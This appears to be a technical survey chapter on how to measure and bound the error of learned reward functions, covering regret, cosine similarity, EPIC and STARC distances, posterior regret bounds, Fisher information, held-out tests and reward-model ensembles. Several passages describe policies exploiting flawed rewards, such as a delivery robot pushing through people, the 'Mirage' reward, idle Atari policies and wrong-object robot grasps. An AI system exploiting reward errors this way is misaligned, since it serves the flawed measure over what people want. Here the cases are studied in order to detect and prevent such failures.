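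Regret measures what people care about, but only for one task and one set of options. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. A robot following the learned reward goes to A and has no regret. If A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) proves that near-perfect performance in a training task guarantees nothing about performance in a test task.

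### Cosine similarity

For a linear reward, the usual measure in robotics is the cosine of the angle between the true weights w and the learned weights ŵ, also called alignment:

cosine similarity = (w · ŵ) / (‖w‖ ‖ŵ‖)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Dividing by the lengths removes scale, and a linear reward has no constant to remove. Unlike regret, the measure doesn't depend on the task, but it also doesn't account for which trajectories the robot can choose from. The weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but in the example above the robot chose the worse of its two options.

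Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that regret can be arbitrarily large even when the cosine is arbitrarily close to 1. This can happen only if the features of the available trajectories can differ without limit. If both weight vectors have length 1 and the features of any two available trajectories are at most D apart, regret cannot exceed D√(2 − 2 × cosine). For the fast and careful trips, this limit is 4, twice the actual regret.

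In one of Wilde and Alonso-Mora's examples, a robot trades path length against jerky movement for a user with weights (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the user's weights. Their regrets are 0.08 and 0.52 on the way to one destination, but 0.17 and 0 on the way to another, so the first estimate is better for one trip and the second is better for the other. They then compared random pairs of weight vectors on navigation, driving and drink-serving tasks. The average correlation between cosine similarity and the reward collected was between 0.41 and 0.45, and in some cases the correlation was negative. Because they drew the estimates at random instead of learning them, many were far from the true weights. These correlations may not hold in the last stages of learning, when all the candidates are close to the true weights.

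*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that computing cosine similarity or regret requires the true weights. A real user's true weights are unknown, so a program can only estimate these two measures.

### Agreement on which option is better

Agreement with a person's choices can be measured without knowing their true reward. The simplest version is accuracy: the share of comparisons in which the learned reward gives the higher value to the option the person chose. Muslimani and colleagues propose a rank correlation that they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

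coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and shifting or rescaling the reward doesn't affect it.

A self-driving car might have a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an average reward of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of these four options, so their rank correlation coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

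Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps engineers choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked on the hungry-and-thirsty task from Booth and colleagues' study. They picked the reward function that trained better policies 65% of the time when shown only the two functions, and 93% of the time when also shown the coefficient. The "expert" rankings used to compute the coefficient came from the task's own scoring rule, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with people who rank inconsistently.

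Agreement weights every pair equally, regardless of how much it matters. In the driving example, the single wrong pair makes the car accept a 10% chance of a crash rather than stay parked when safe driving is impossible. A high score on some pairs therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, and the choice of pairs matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares reward models by how much they improve language models in training. Accuracy on examples from the training set predicted this improvement much better than accuracy on the public test set RewardBench2, which was negatively correlated with it.

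### EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to compare two reward functions without training anything. It first removes shaping by replacing each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over situations S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. If shaping raises the potential of s by one point, R(s, a, s′) falls by one. So does the average of R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts, and the two changes cancel. The other terms do the same for s′ and for constants. The distance then depends on ρ, the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps:

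EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores scale, so two rewards that differ only by shaping and rescaling are at distance 0. Opposite rewards are at distance 1, and uncorrelated ones at about 0.71. EPIC also detects differences that would matter only in another environment. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a robot on a grid, at distance 0.27, that lead to the same route when the robot moves reliably but to different routes when it may slip off a cliff.

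A small distance limits the regret of the policy that is best under the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖ / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K is large when the best policies often take steps that are rare in the sample. In a task with 32 situations and four actions, K can be as high as 4,096 even when the samples are evenly spread, so the limit can be far above any possible regret.

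In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues object to judging regret against ‖R‖. If the delivery robot's reward changes by 100 points with the weather but by only one point with its own choices, a guarantee that it loses no more than 5 points, though small compared with 100, allows it to make the worst possible choices. EPIC also provides no lower limit on regret. Gleave and colleagues observe that no distance could provide one in every environment, because if the next situation is random whatever the robot does, every policy is equally good and no reward can cause regret.

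### STARC metrics

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. Skalse and colleagues obtain a lower limit as well as an upper one by fixing the environment. Their calculation has three steps. The first replaces each reward R with a standard version c(R) that removes shaping and also evens out rewards over the possible outcomes of each action, as in the lift example. One way to do this is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

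where V(s) is the total reward that some fixed reference policy would collect on average from situation s, and the average is over where the action may lead. The result is how much better or worse an action is than the reference policy's usual choice. The second step divides c(R) by its size to remove scale. The third measures an ordinary distance between the two results:

STARC distance = m(c(R₁) / n(c(R₁)), c(R₂) / n(c(R₂)))

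Here n measures size and m measures distance. Different choices of c, n and m give different members of the family.

A STARC distance behaves like the angle between the two rewards after removing every direction in which the robot's behaviour can't vary. Cosine similarity keeps those directions, which is why it can be misleading. The fast and careful trips differ only along the direction (1, −1), where the true weights (0.8, 0.6) give +0.2 and the learned weights (0.6, 0.8) give −0.2. So the weights rank the two trips in opposite order, even though the weight vectors are close.

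Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one, and suppose the robot switches from one policy to another that R₂ rates at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that the true reward lost in any such switch is at most

U × (best − worst) × d

where d is the STARC distance, "best − worst" is the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, and U is a constant. They also prove that some such switch always loses at least L × (best − worst) × d, where L is a smaller constant. If U were 2 and L were 0.5, a distance of 0.1 would mean that the worst switch loses between 5% and 20% of the gap. The upper bound makes a small distance a guarantee of safety. The lower bound rules out false alarms, in the sense that a large distance always corresponds to some costly switch that the learned reward would endorse. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the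 same order.

Training may never make the harmful switch, so a large distance can occur with no regret in practice. The theorems also prove only that U and L exist for a given environment and metric. In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial tasks, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with the regret of the best policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Larger tasks require estimating distances from samples, and these estimates can be poor. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two rewards that differed only by shaping was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for a reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, so they are more useful for ranking candidates than for certifying one.

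### Why a small average error can allow large regret

EPIC's limit on regret contains K because the steps in a sample may not be the ones the robot later takes. An average over the sample has the same weakness. Suppose the delivery robot has three ways to deal with people in a corridor:

| Behaviour | Share of trajectories judged | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for them to pass | 40% | 5 | 5 |
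| Go around them | 59.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Push through | 0.1% | −50 | 10 |

The learned reward is exactly right for 99.9% of the trajectories, so its average error is 0.001 × 60, or 0.06. Only about one random pair in 500 includes the rare behaviour, so the learned reward's accuracy on comparisons is about 99.8%. But a robot that maximises this reward always pushes through, and its regret is 58.

Making the rare behaviour ten times rarer would reduce the average error to 0.006 without changing the regret. If the shares stay fixed, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. An error at one behaviour adds to the average in proportion to that behaviour's share, so regret can't exceed the average error divided by the smallest share, here 0.06 / 0.001 = 60. To guarantee a regret below 1, the average error must be below 0.001. Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove general versions of both results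 in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error ensures low regret, but for any fixed level of error, some distributions permit high regret.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show that their own distance has this problem. A simulated robot must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured EPIC distances from the true reward using steps from a random policy, from an expert and from a mixture of the two:

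| Reward used in training | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | True reward collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random steps, Mirage appears four times closer to the truth than the reward learned from comparisons, yet training on it produces a far worse policy. Neither the random policy nor the expert goes near the misleading spot, but the mixture does because it gets past the wall like the expert and then wanders. Mirage is an artificial case, but for any learned reward, a sample that misses the places where the reward is wrong can understate its error.

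A similar failure occurs with a robot reward model that nobody designed to mislead. *CriticHack* (2026) finds that overall accuracy hides how the model scores robots that handle the wrong object. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, so successes and wrong-object failures can increase together. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most. In one case, wrong-object attempts received those scores, and the success rate fell. A rising success rate early in training is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

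### Training a fresh policy

A more demanding test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch and score that policy with the true reward. Many systems train a policy and a reward together, using people's comparisons of the policy's trajectories. If that policy behaves well, the whole process worked, but a new policy trained on the learned reward alone may still fail to learn the task.

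McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah and artificial answers generated from the true reward. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. With more training, the original policy did better but the fresh policies did worse. The likely reason is that the learned reward was based on too few examples of the clumsy movements a policy makes early in training. A well-trained policy behaves mostly well, and the comparisons in the 8-million-step runs were concentrated on high-reward trajectories.

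Gleave and colleagues had seen something similar with rewards learned from demonstrations. In the maze task, policies trained alongside two such rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. But fresh policies trained on the same rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

McKinney and colleagues traced the cause more directly in a small world of two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in one of them. The original policy rarely visited the other room, so the comparisons gave little information about the reward there, and a single network sometimes predicted falsely high values. Some fresh policies went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks reduced the overestimates, and every fresh policy then did at least as well as the original. The longer training that did so much harm on HalfCheetah had no significant effect in the small tasks,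 so the causes probably vary from task to task. The test also requires a full training run for each fresh policy, and with a real user, someone has to watch the new behaviour and judge it.

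## Estimating the error from the answers themselves

With a real user, a program can't compute regret, cosine similarity or a STARC distance, but it can estimate the error in three ways. It can check how much the reward functions that fit the answers disagree, calculate how precisely the questions asked so far determine the weights, or ask new questions and count how often the learned reward predicts the answers. The first two methods need no extra answers, but they depend on the response model. The third takes more of the person's time, but it tests the reward's predictions without assuming a response model.

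### Disagreement between plausible rewards

Suppose the program draws two weight vectors at random from its posterior, then treats one as the person's true weights and the other as the learned ones. The distance between them is a guess at the error, and the average over many such pairs is an estimate of it. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, write this as

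expected agreement = E[f(R_w, R_w′)], with w and w′ both drawn from p(w | answers)

where f can be any measure of how well two rewards agree, such as cosine similarity or the negative of the EPIC distance.

The delivery robot starts with three equally likely candidates, so there are nine equally likely pairs of draws. Three pairs contain the same candidate twice and have a cosine similarity of 1. Two pairs combine Speed only with Clearance only and have a similarity of 0. The other four combine Balanced with one of the other candidates and have a similarity of 0.707. The average similarity is about 0.65. After the answer "A", the candidates' probabilities are 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33, and the average rises to 0.78.

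Reporting the average of the candidates' weights works better than reporting a random draw. Here, the expected cosine similarity between that average and the person's weights is 0.88. Disagreement between draws therefore slightly overestimates the error in the average.

These figures are correct on average over many people whose true weights follow the starting probabilities and whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, but they can be far off for one person. For example, the program reports an expected similarity of 0.78 after a person chooses A. The expected similarity between a random draw and that person's true weights is 0.82 if they care only about speed, but 0.32 if they care only about clearance and chose A by mistake.

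The estimate also requires that some candidate reward predicts the person's answers about as well as the true reward would. Ellis and colleagues call this a mild assumption, but it fails if the person cares about noise and no feature measures it. The draws can then come to agree almost perfectly and all be wrong in the same way.

The measure f should reflect how people will use the reward. One measure that Ellis and colleagues propose compares two rewards over a chosen set of questions. It measures how probable the choices made under one reward would be under the other, and vice versa. If people judge trajectories in a simulator but the reward will be used to control a real robot, Ellis and colleagues recommend using the real robot's trajectories for this set.

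### Bounds on the loss of a policy

The same draws can give an upper limit on regret. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this in three steps:

1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior.
2. Treat each one as the true reward and compute the regret of the robot's policy under it.
3. Sort these regrets and read off a high percentile, such as the 95th.

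Financial analysts call this percentile the value at risk. If the response model and prior are right, there is a 95% probability that the true regret is no higher.

Suppose the delivery robot can make the fast trip, with features (10, 0), or the careful one, with features (0, 10). After the answer "A", it picks the fast trip. The regret is 0 under Speed only and under Balanced, which values the trips equally, and 10 under Clearance only. The probability of Clearance only is 8%, so the 90th percentile of regret is 0 and the 95th is 10. A second "A" to the same query lowers that probability to 1.4%. The 95th percentile then drops to 0, but the 99th is still 10. When a few unlikely reward functions account for all the possible regret, the bound depends heavily on the percentile, which someone has to choose according to how bad a failure would be.

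A percentile estimated from a finite sample can be lower than the true one, so Brown and Niekum use a slightly larger regret from the sample as the bound. With 1,000 draws, the 950th smallest regret is the plain estimate of the 95th percentile, and the 961st smallest is a limit that exceeds the true percentile with 95% confidence. This calculation treats the draws as independent, but successive positions of a random walk are similar, so 1,000 of them give less information than 1,000 independent draws.

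Brown and Niekum tested the method with demonstrations instead of comparisons, on 200 random navigation tasks where they knew the true reward. The 95th-percentile bound was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of the tasks. An older theoretical bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee what the new bound achieved with one. The older bound needs more because it has to hold for any reward, including ones the demonstration makes very unlikely.

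A driving simulation shows why those unlikely rewards matter. The researchers gave the program one demonstration of a car that changed lanes at random and never hit anyone, then had it rank three policies: one that drove safely but preferred the right lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. A bound based on the worst possible reward ranked the safe policy last because its lane use differed most from the demonstration. The posterior bound ranked all three correctly, with limits of 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 on their loss.

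The bound becomes too low when the program overestimates how reliable people are. In another test, the simulated demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. The bounds were accurate when the rationality parameter was between 1 and 10, but at 50 they often fell below the true regret, because the program treated the random actions as evidence about the reward.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the bound into a rule for when to stop asking. They first divide regret by the gap between the best policy and a random one:

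normalised regret = (best − robot) / (best − random)

A normalised regret of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. A user can therefore ask for "at most 10%" without knowing the units of the reward. The robot stops once the chosen percentile of normalised regret is below that threshold. On a small grid with four features, the bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations and were almost always at least as high as the true value. The rule doesn't require demonstrations, so it would also work with a posterior based on comparisons.

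### What the bounds look like with comparisons

Sampling the posterior takes much less computation with comparisons than with demonstrations. With demonstrations, the program has to find the best behaviour under each candidate reward before it can calculate how likely the demonstrated action was. With comparisons and a linear reward, it only needs the total features of the trajectories people compared. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used this in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* to learn rewards for Atari video games. They trained a neural network to turn each screen into 64 features, froze it, and sampled only the weights on those features. From 66 comparisons, a laptop drew 100,000 weight vectors in about five minutes. With demonstrations, a single draw would have taken more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor.

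Regret would still require the best policy under each draw, so they bounded the policy's total reward instead. The program measures a policy's average features once and multiplies them by each sampled weight vector. It then reads off the 5th percentile, a level that the true reward should exceed with 95% probability. In the shooting game Beam Rider, they compared policies at several stages of training with one that does nothing at all:

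| Policy | Average predicted reward | 5th percentile | Real game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least trained | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Most trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

Doing nothing keeps the game running for 99,994 steps, until the emulator times out. The average learned reward was slightly positive per step, so this useless policy had the highest predicted total. But a small uncertainty about each step's reward adds up to a large one over nearly 100,000 steps, so the policy's 5th-percentile total was low.

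In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, choosing between two policies by their 5th percentiles would have meant picking the useless one. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points but had a 5th percentile of −370. A policy that never released the ball scored 0 and had a 5th percentile of 1.0. The better policy's 5th percentile was low because the comparisons contained little evidence about what happens once the ball reaches the upper bricks, as the best demonstration had scored only 32.

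The researchers fixed this by adding two trajectories, one game by the strong policy ranked above all the demonstrations and one by the idle policy ranked below them. The 5th percentiles then became 289 for the strong policy and −13.5 for the idle policy. A poor bound can therefore show which behaviour to ask about next. The rankings in these experiments came from the games' real scores, so they contained no human mistakes.

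### How precisely the questions determine the weights

Sampling from a posterior shows the remaining uncertainty but doesn't explain which questions reduced it. Fisher information does. Let ψ be the features of A minus those of B, and let p = σ(w · ψ) be the probability that the person chooses A. If they choose A, the slope of the log-likelihood is (1 − p)ψ. If they choose B, it is −pψ. At the true weights, these slopes average to zero, since p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. Fisher information is the average of the slope multiplied by itself:

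I = p(1 − p)²ψψᵀ + (1 − p)p²ψψᵀ = p(1 − p)ψψᵀ

Here ψψᵀ is a table of products, with one row and one column for each feature. The information also gives the curvature of the log-likelihood, so when it is high, the log-likelihood has a sharp peak and few other weights fit nearly as well.

A large feature difference makes the ψψᵀ term in the formula large, but it usually also makes the answer predictable. When the answer is predictable, p is near 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is close to zero and the answer provides little information about the weights.

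Information from separate answers adds up. The inverse of the total approximates the variance of the maximum-likelihood weights ŵ when there are many answers. For two trajectories whose features differ by z, the approximate 95% interval for the difference in reward is

z · ŵ ± 1.96 × √(zᵀ I⁻¹ z)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth.

The simplest case is a reward with one feature and a true weight of 1. Suppose the person answers 100 questions, all with the same feature difference:

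| Feature difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Information per answer | Expected mistakes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 27 | 0.23 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

A difference of 2.4 is best here. Questions with a difference of 1 would need about 223 answers to reach the same precision, and questions with a difference of 6 would need about 495. But the best difference depends on the weight the program is estimating. If the true weight were 2, the best difference would be 1.2.

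In the last row, where the difference is 6, there is a 78% chance that the person makes no mistakes in 100 answers. If so, there is no best-fitting weight, just as after the single answer "A", and the standard error of 0.34 is meaningless. The approximation needs enough answers for several mistakes to occur, which would take thousands at this difference.

With two features, the information can be high in one direction and zero in another. Suppose the delivery robot's user cares only about speed and answers 100 queries, all with the feature difference (2, −2). The standard error for the reward difference in that query is about 0.31. But the total information is a multiple of

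| | Speed | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | 4 | −4 |
| **Clearance** | −4 | 4 |

which has no inverse. The standard error for the value of gaining both speed and clearance is infinite, however many times the person answers the same query.

Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that an interval can be wide and still settle which option is better. If the reward of A minus the reward of B lies between 3 and 9, A is better. An interval from −0.2 to 0.4 is much narrower but leaves the question open, because it includes zero.

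### Guarantees for a limited number of answers

The 1.96 in the interval is valid only in the limit of many answers. Zhao and Jun use a version that holds for a finite number:

|z · (ŵ − w)| ≤ 2.4 × √(zᵀ I⁻¹ z) × √log(2(2 + t) / δ)

where t is the number of different questions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. It requires every question to be well covered by the others, which in the one-weight case with a feature difference of 1 and δ = 0.05 takes at least 1,916 answers. The interval is then 5.3 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. This is the price of a guarantee that doesn't depend on an approximation.

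The theorem also requires that the questions not depend on the answers. A program that picks each question based on the last answer breaks this condition, since an early mistake affects both the estimate and the next question. Liu and colleagues describe intervals that stay valid under adaptive questions, uneven prompts and a mix of annotators as a largely open problem. A posterior doesn't need this condition. As long as the program chooses questions using only earlier answers, the choice adds no evidence about the weights, and Bayes' rule gives the same result as if the questions had been fixed in advance.

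Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound for all the weights at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√(average of ((ŵ − w) · ψᵢ)² over the questions asked) ≤ C × √((k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

where k is the number of features, n is the number of answers and C is a fixed constant. The left side is the typical error in the predicted difference in reward. The bound halves when the number of answers quadruples, and it grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Because the lemma doesn't give a value for C, it shows how the error shrinks but can't give a particular user's error.

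The constant γ comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. If L is the largest possible length of a feature vector and B that of the weight vector, then

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

This is the value of p(1 − p) when the difference in reward is LB. Raising LB from 1 to 5 makes the bound about 30 times larger, and it would take about 875 times as many answers to make up for it.

The average on the left covers only the questions that people answered, so the bound doesn't limit the error in other directions. Suppose every question has the feature difference (2, −2) and the estimated weights are wrong by (3, 3). Each term in the average is then (3 × 2 − 3 × 2)², or zero. Suppose instead that one question in 1,000 has the difference (1, 1). The prediction for that question is wrong by 6, but the root-mean-square error over all the questions is 0.19. A robot that later chooses between options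 that differ in this way could lose far more reward than we would expect from the bound.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this can produce a bad policy. They construct a problem with four actions in which a robot that follows the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of answers above one. When they simulated this problem with 10 to 500 answers, the error in the weights shrank as expected, but the policy remained poor. An option that people have rarely compared can win once by luck and get a high estimated reward, and the robot then chooses it.

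Their remedy is to choose a policy pessimistically. The program keeps every weight vector that satisfies the bound, rates each policy by the lowest reward any of those vectors gives it, and picks the policy with the highest rating. In the same four-action problem, the regret of this policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A pessimistic method must measure reward against a reference point, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose two options have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them tests only the second feature, since they share the first. The total reward of (1, 1) is then completely uncertain, so any cautious program would avoid it, even though its advantage over (1, 0) may be well known. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure each option against a common reference, and suggest using the features that appear most often in the data.

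All these results assume a linear reward. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, use a set that works for more general rewards and for questions chosen adaptively. The program first finds the reward with the lowest total cross-entropy loss on the answers. It then keeps every reward whose loss is within a margin of that minimum:

loss(R) ≤ lowest loss + margin

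With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true reward function after every answer, so this guarantee holds however often the program checks the set and whenever it stops. Each reward function in the set gives a difference in reward between two options, and the uncertainty about those options is the largest such difference minus the smallest.

The margin is large. For rewards between −S and S, it is

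2.5 + 60(2S + 1) × log(N × (e + log(1 + t)) / δ)

where t is the number of answers and N measures how many distinct rewards are possible. Take the delivery robot's three candidates, with rewards between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.05. If the user cares only about speed and keeps answering the original query, the program needs about 750 answers to exclude Clearance only. The posterior odds against Clearance only would typically pass 1,000 to 1 after about five answers. Both calculations use the Bradley–Terry model. The difference is that the posterior also relies on a prior and makes no promise about any particular person, while the set must contain the true reward with high probability whatever it is. For a user with a few dozen questions' worth of patience, the posterior is the more practical choice.

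### Fresh answers to random questions

Every estimate so far would be wrong if people answered in a way that the response model doesn't allow. A simple check is to set aside some questions, never train on the answers, and measure the learned reward's accuracy on them. If the reward agrees with a share a of m answers, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / m)

With 80% agreement on 200 answers, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points, so the agreement over all such questions is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 6,000 answers, which is feasible for a company that pays annotators but not for someone teaching a robot at home.

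The calculation works for any kind of reward, without a response model. It requires test questions drawn at random from the questions that matter, and answers that were not used in training.

Questions that a program chose in order to learn don't meet the first condition. Suppose the learned reward agrees with the person on 55% of close calls, which make up a tenth of all possible questions, and on 95% of the rest. Its overall agreement is 91%. A program that looks for uncertain cases might choose close calls for 80% of its questions, and the agreement across all the questions it asked would then be only 63%.

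The bias can also be in the opposite direction. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) describes a simulation in which the researchers controlled how far 30 labelled examples lay from the boundary between two classes. They tested a classifier on parts of this sample that it hadn't been trained on. Because those parts came from the same unrepresentative sample, the estimate of the classifier's performance was too high for some placements.

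Reweighting the answers can correct the bias. In the example, close calls are 10% of all questions but 80% of those asked, so each gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125. The other questions get 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. The weighted agreement is 0.8 × 0.125 × 55% + 0.2 × 4.5 × 95%, which is 91% again. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give exact weights for a program that never asks the same question twice:

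weight of the m-th answer = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where N is the number of possible questions, M is the number asked and q is the probability with which the program picked this one. When N is much larger than M, the weight is close to 1 / (Nq), as in the example.

The correction works only if every question had some chance of being picked. If the program in the example never asked the easy questions, the weighted estimate would leave out their mistakes and put the error rate at 4.5% instead of 9%. Farquhar and colleagues suggest asking a completely random question with a small fixed probability. Their weights also don't correct for training and testing on the same answers, so a test still needs new ones.

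*Active Testing* shows that choosing test questions deliberately, with suitable probabilities, can even make the weighted estimate vary much less than one from random questions. But the best questions for learning aren't the best for testing. In the example, 200 random questions give a margin of 4.0 points. If 80% of the questions are chosen from close calls instead, the margin rises to 6.2, because each of the few easy questions then has a large weight. If 25% are chosen from close calls, the margin falls to 3.5.

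### Why a perfect reward can fail the test

People make mistakes in test answers too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the difference in reward is 1 in every test question, even the person's true reward would agree with only 73% of their answers. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated answers differed from the answer a person without noise would have given, so a perfect reward would match only about 66% of them. An agreement of 80% could therefore mean a perfect reward on hard questions or a mediocre one on easy questions.

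Asking some questions twice helps to locate the ceiling. Let r be the share of repeated questions to which the person gives the same answer both times. If the two answers are independent, the agreement of a perfect reward lies between r and

(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If a person repeats their answer 68% of the time, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if all the questions are equally hard, and 68% if some are obvious and the rest are coin tosses. People who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, which makes the estimated ceiling too high.

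If the person were equally likely to make a mistake on every question, a simple formula would correct for the mistakes. With a 10% chance of a mistake, a learned reward function that matched 80% of the answers would match (0.8 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2), or 87.5%, of the person's real preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes are concentrated on questions where the two options have similar rewards, so the correction no longer works. Choosing the wrong option on those questions also loses the least reward, so low agreement on them may do little harm.

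A reward can score well on a test and still have a serious fault. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* distinguishes between rewards that match every answer in a finite sample and rewards that would match the person on every possible pair. A reward that matches all 200 answers in a test could still have an error rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The delivery robot that pushed through people in the corridor had a reward that was wrong on about one random pair in 500. About two times in three, a test of 200 random pairs would include none that the reward got wrong, so the reward would get a perfect score.

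Liu and colleagues also think agreement on held-out comparisons is not enough once a policy maximises the reward. A more relevant test would use questions about what the trained robot does. One comparison between pushing through and waiting would reveal the fault, which 200 random pairs would probably miss.

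## Error estimates for neural reward models

The Fisher information is a table with four entries for a reward with two features, but for a network with 7 billion parameters it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and fill around 200 million one-terabyte disks. It would also have no inverse, because a few hundred thousand comparisons can't determine billions of parameters. Sampling from the exact posterior is no easier, because every step of the random walk would require running the network on all the comparisons, and the walk would have billions of directions to explore.

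Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that classical intervals apply to a fixed list of items, each with one score, whereas in language modeling a reward model has to score new replies that nobody has compared. Engineers therefore use approximations, which differ in what they output and in the assumptions they need to be reliable.

### Limited data and noisy answers

Suppose a reward model gives a 50% probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B. Its training data may include many similar comparisons on which people were evenly split, or no similar comparisons at all. Researchers call uncertainty from noise in the answers aleatoric and uncertainty from limited data epistemic. Collecting more answers reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

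A single probability can't distinguish the two cases, but several models trained on the same data can:

total variance = variance of the models' probabilities + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If two models both predict 50%, the terms are 0 and 0.25. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, they are 0.16 and 0.09. The average prediction is 50% and the total variance is 0.25 both times, but more answers would help only in the second case.

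### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that differ in their random starting points or training data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made several copies of one pretrained language model and gave each a new last layer with random weights. They trained each entire copy on its own random half of the comparisons. For any reply, the average of the members' rewards is the estimate r, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty u. An interval is r ± c × u, where the engineer chooses c.

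Each ensemble member takes as much compute to train as an ordinary reward model, so ensembles tend to be small. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that with five members, the estimated variance typically has an error of about 71%. The formula behind that figure gives 32% for 20 members.

Some methods use less computation than training several full models. An engineer can freeze the language model and train many small networks, called heads, on its final features, or train several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the frozen model's layers. Dropout needs only one trained model, which scores each reply several times with a different random selection of features switched off. The spread of the scores serves as the uncertainty estimate. Sharing features hides some errors. If the frozen model gives a correct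 reply and a subtly wrong one the same features, each head gives the two replies equal scores, so the heads don't disagree about how the replies compare.

The members also need a common zero point, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how replies compare. Suppose one member gives two replies rewards of 8 and 6, and another gives them 108 and 106. The difference is 2 for both members, but the standard deviation of each reply's reward is about 71. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, reduces this problem by adding a training penalty that keeps each member's rewards centred on zero.

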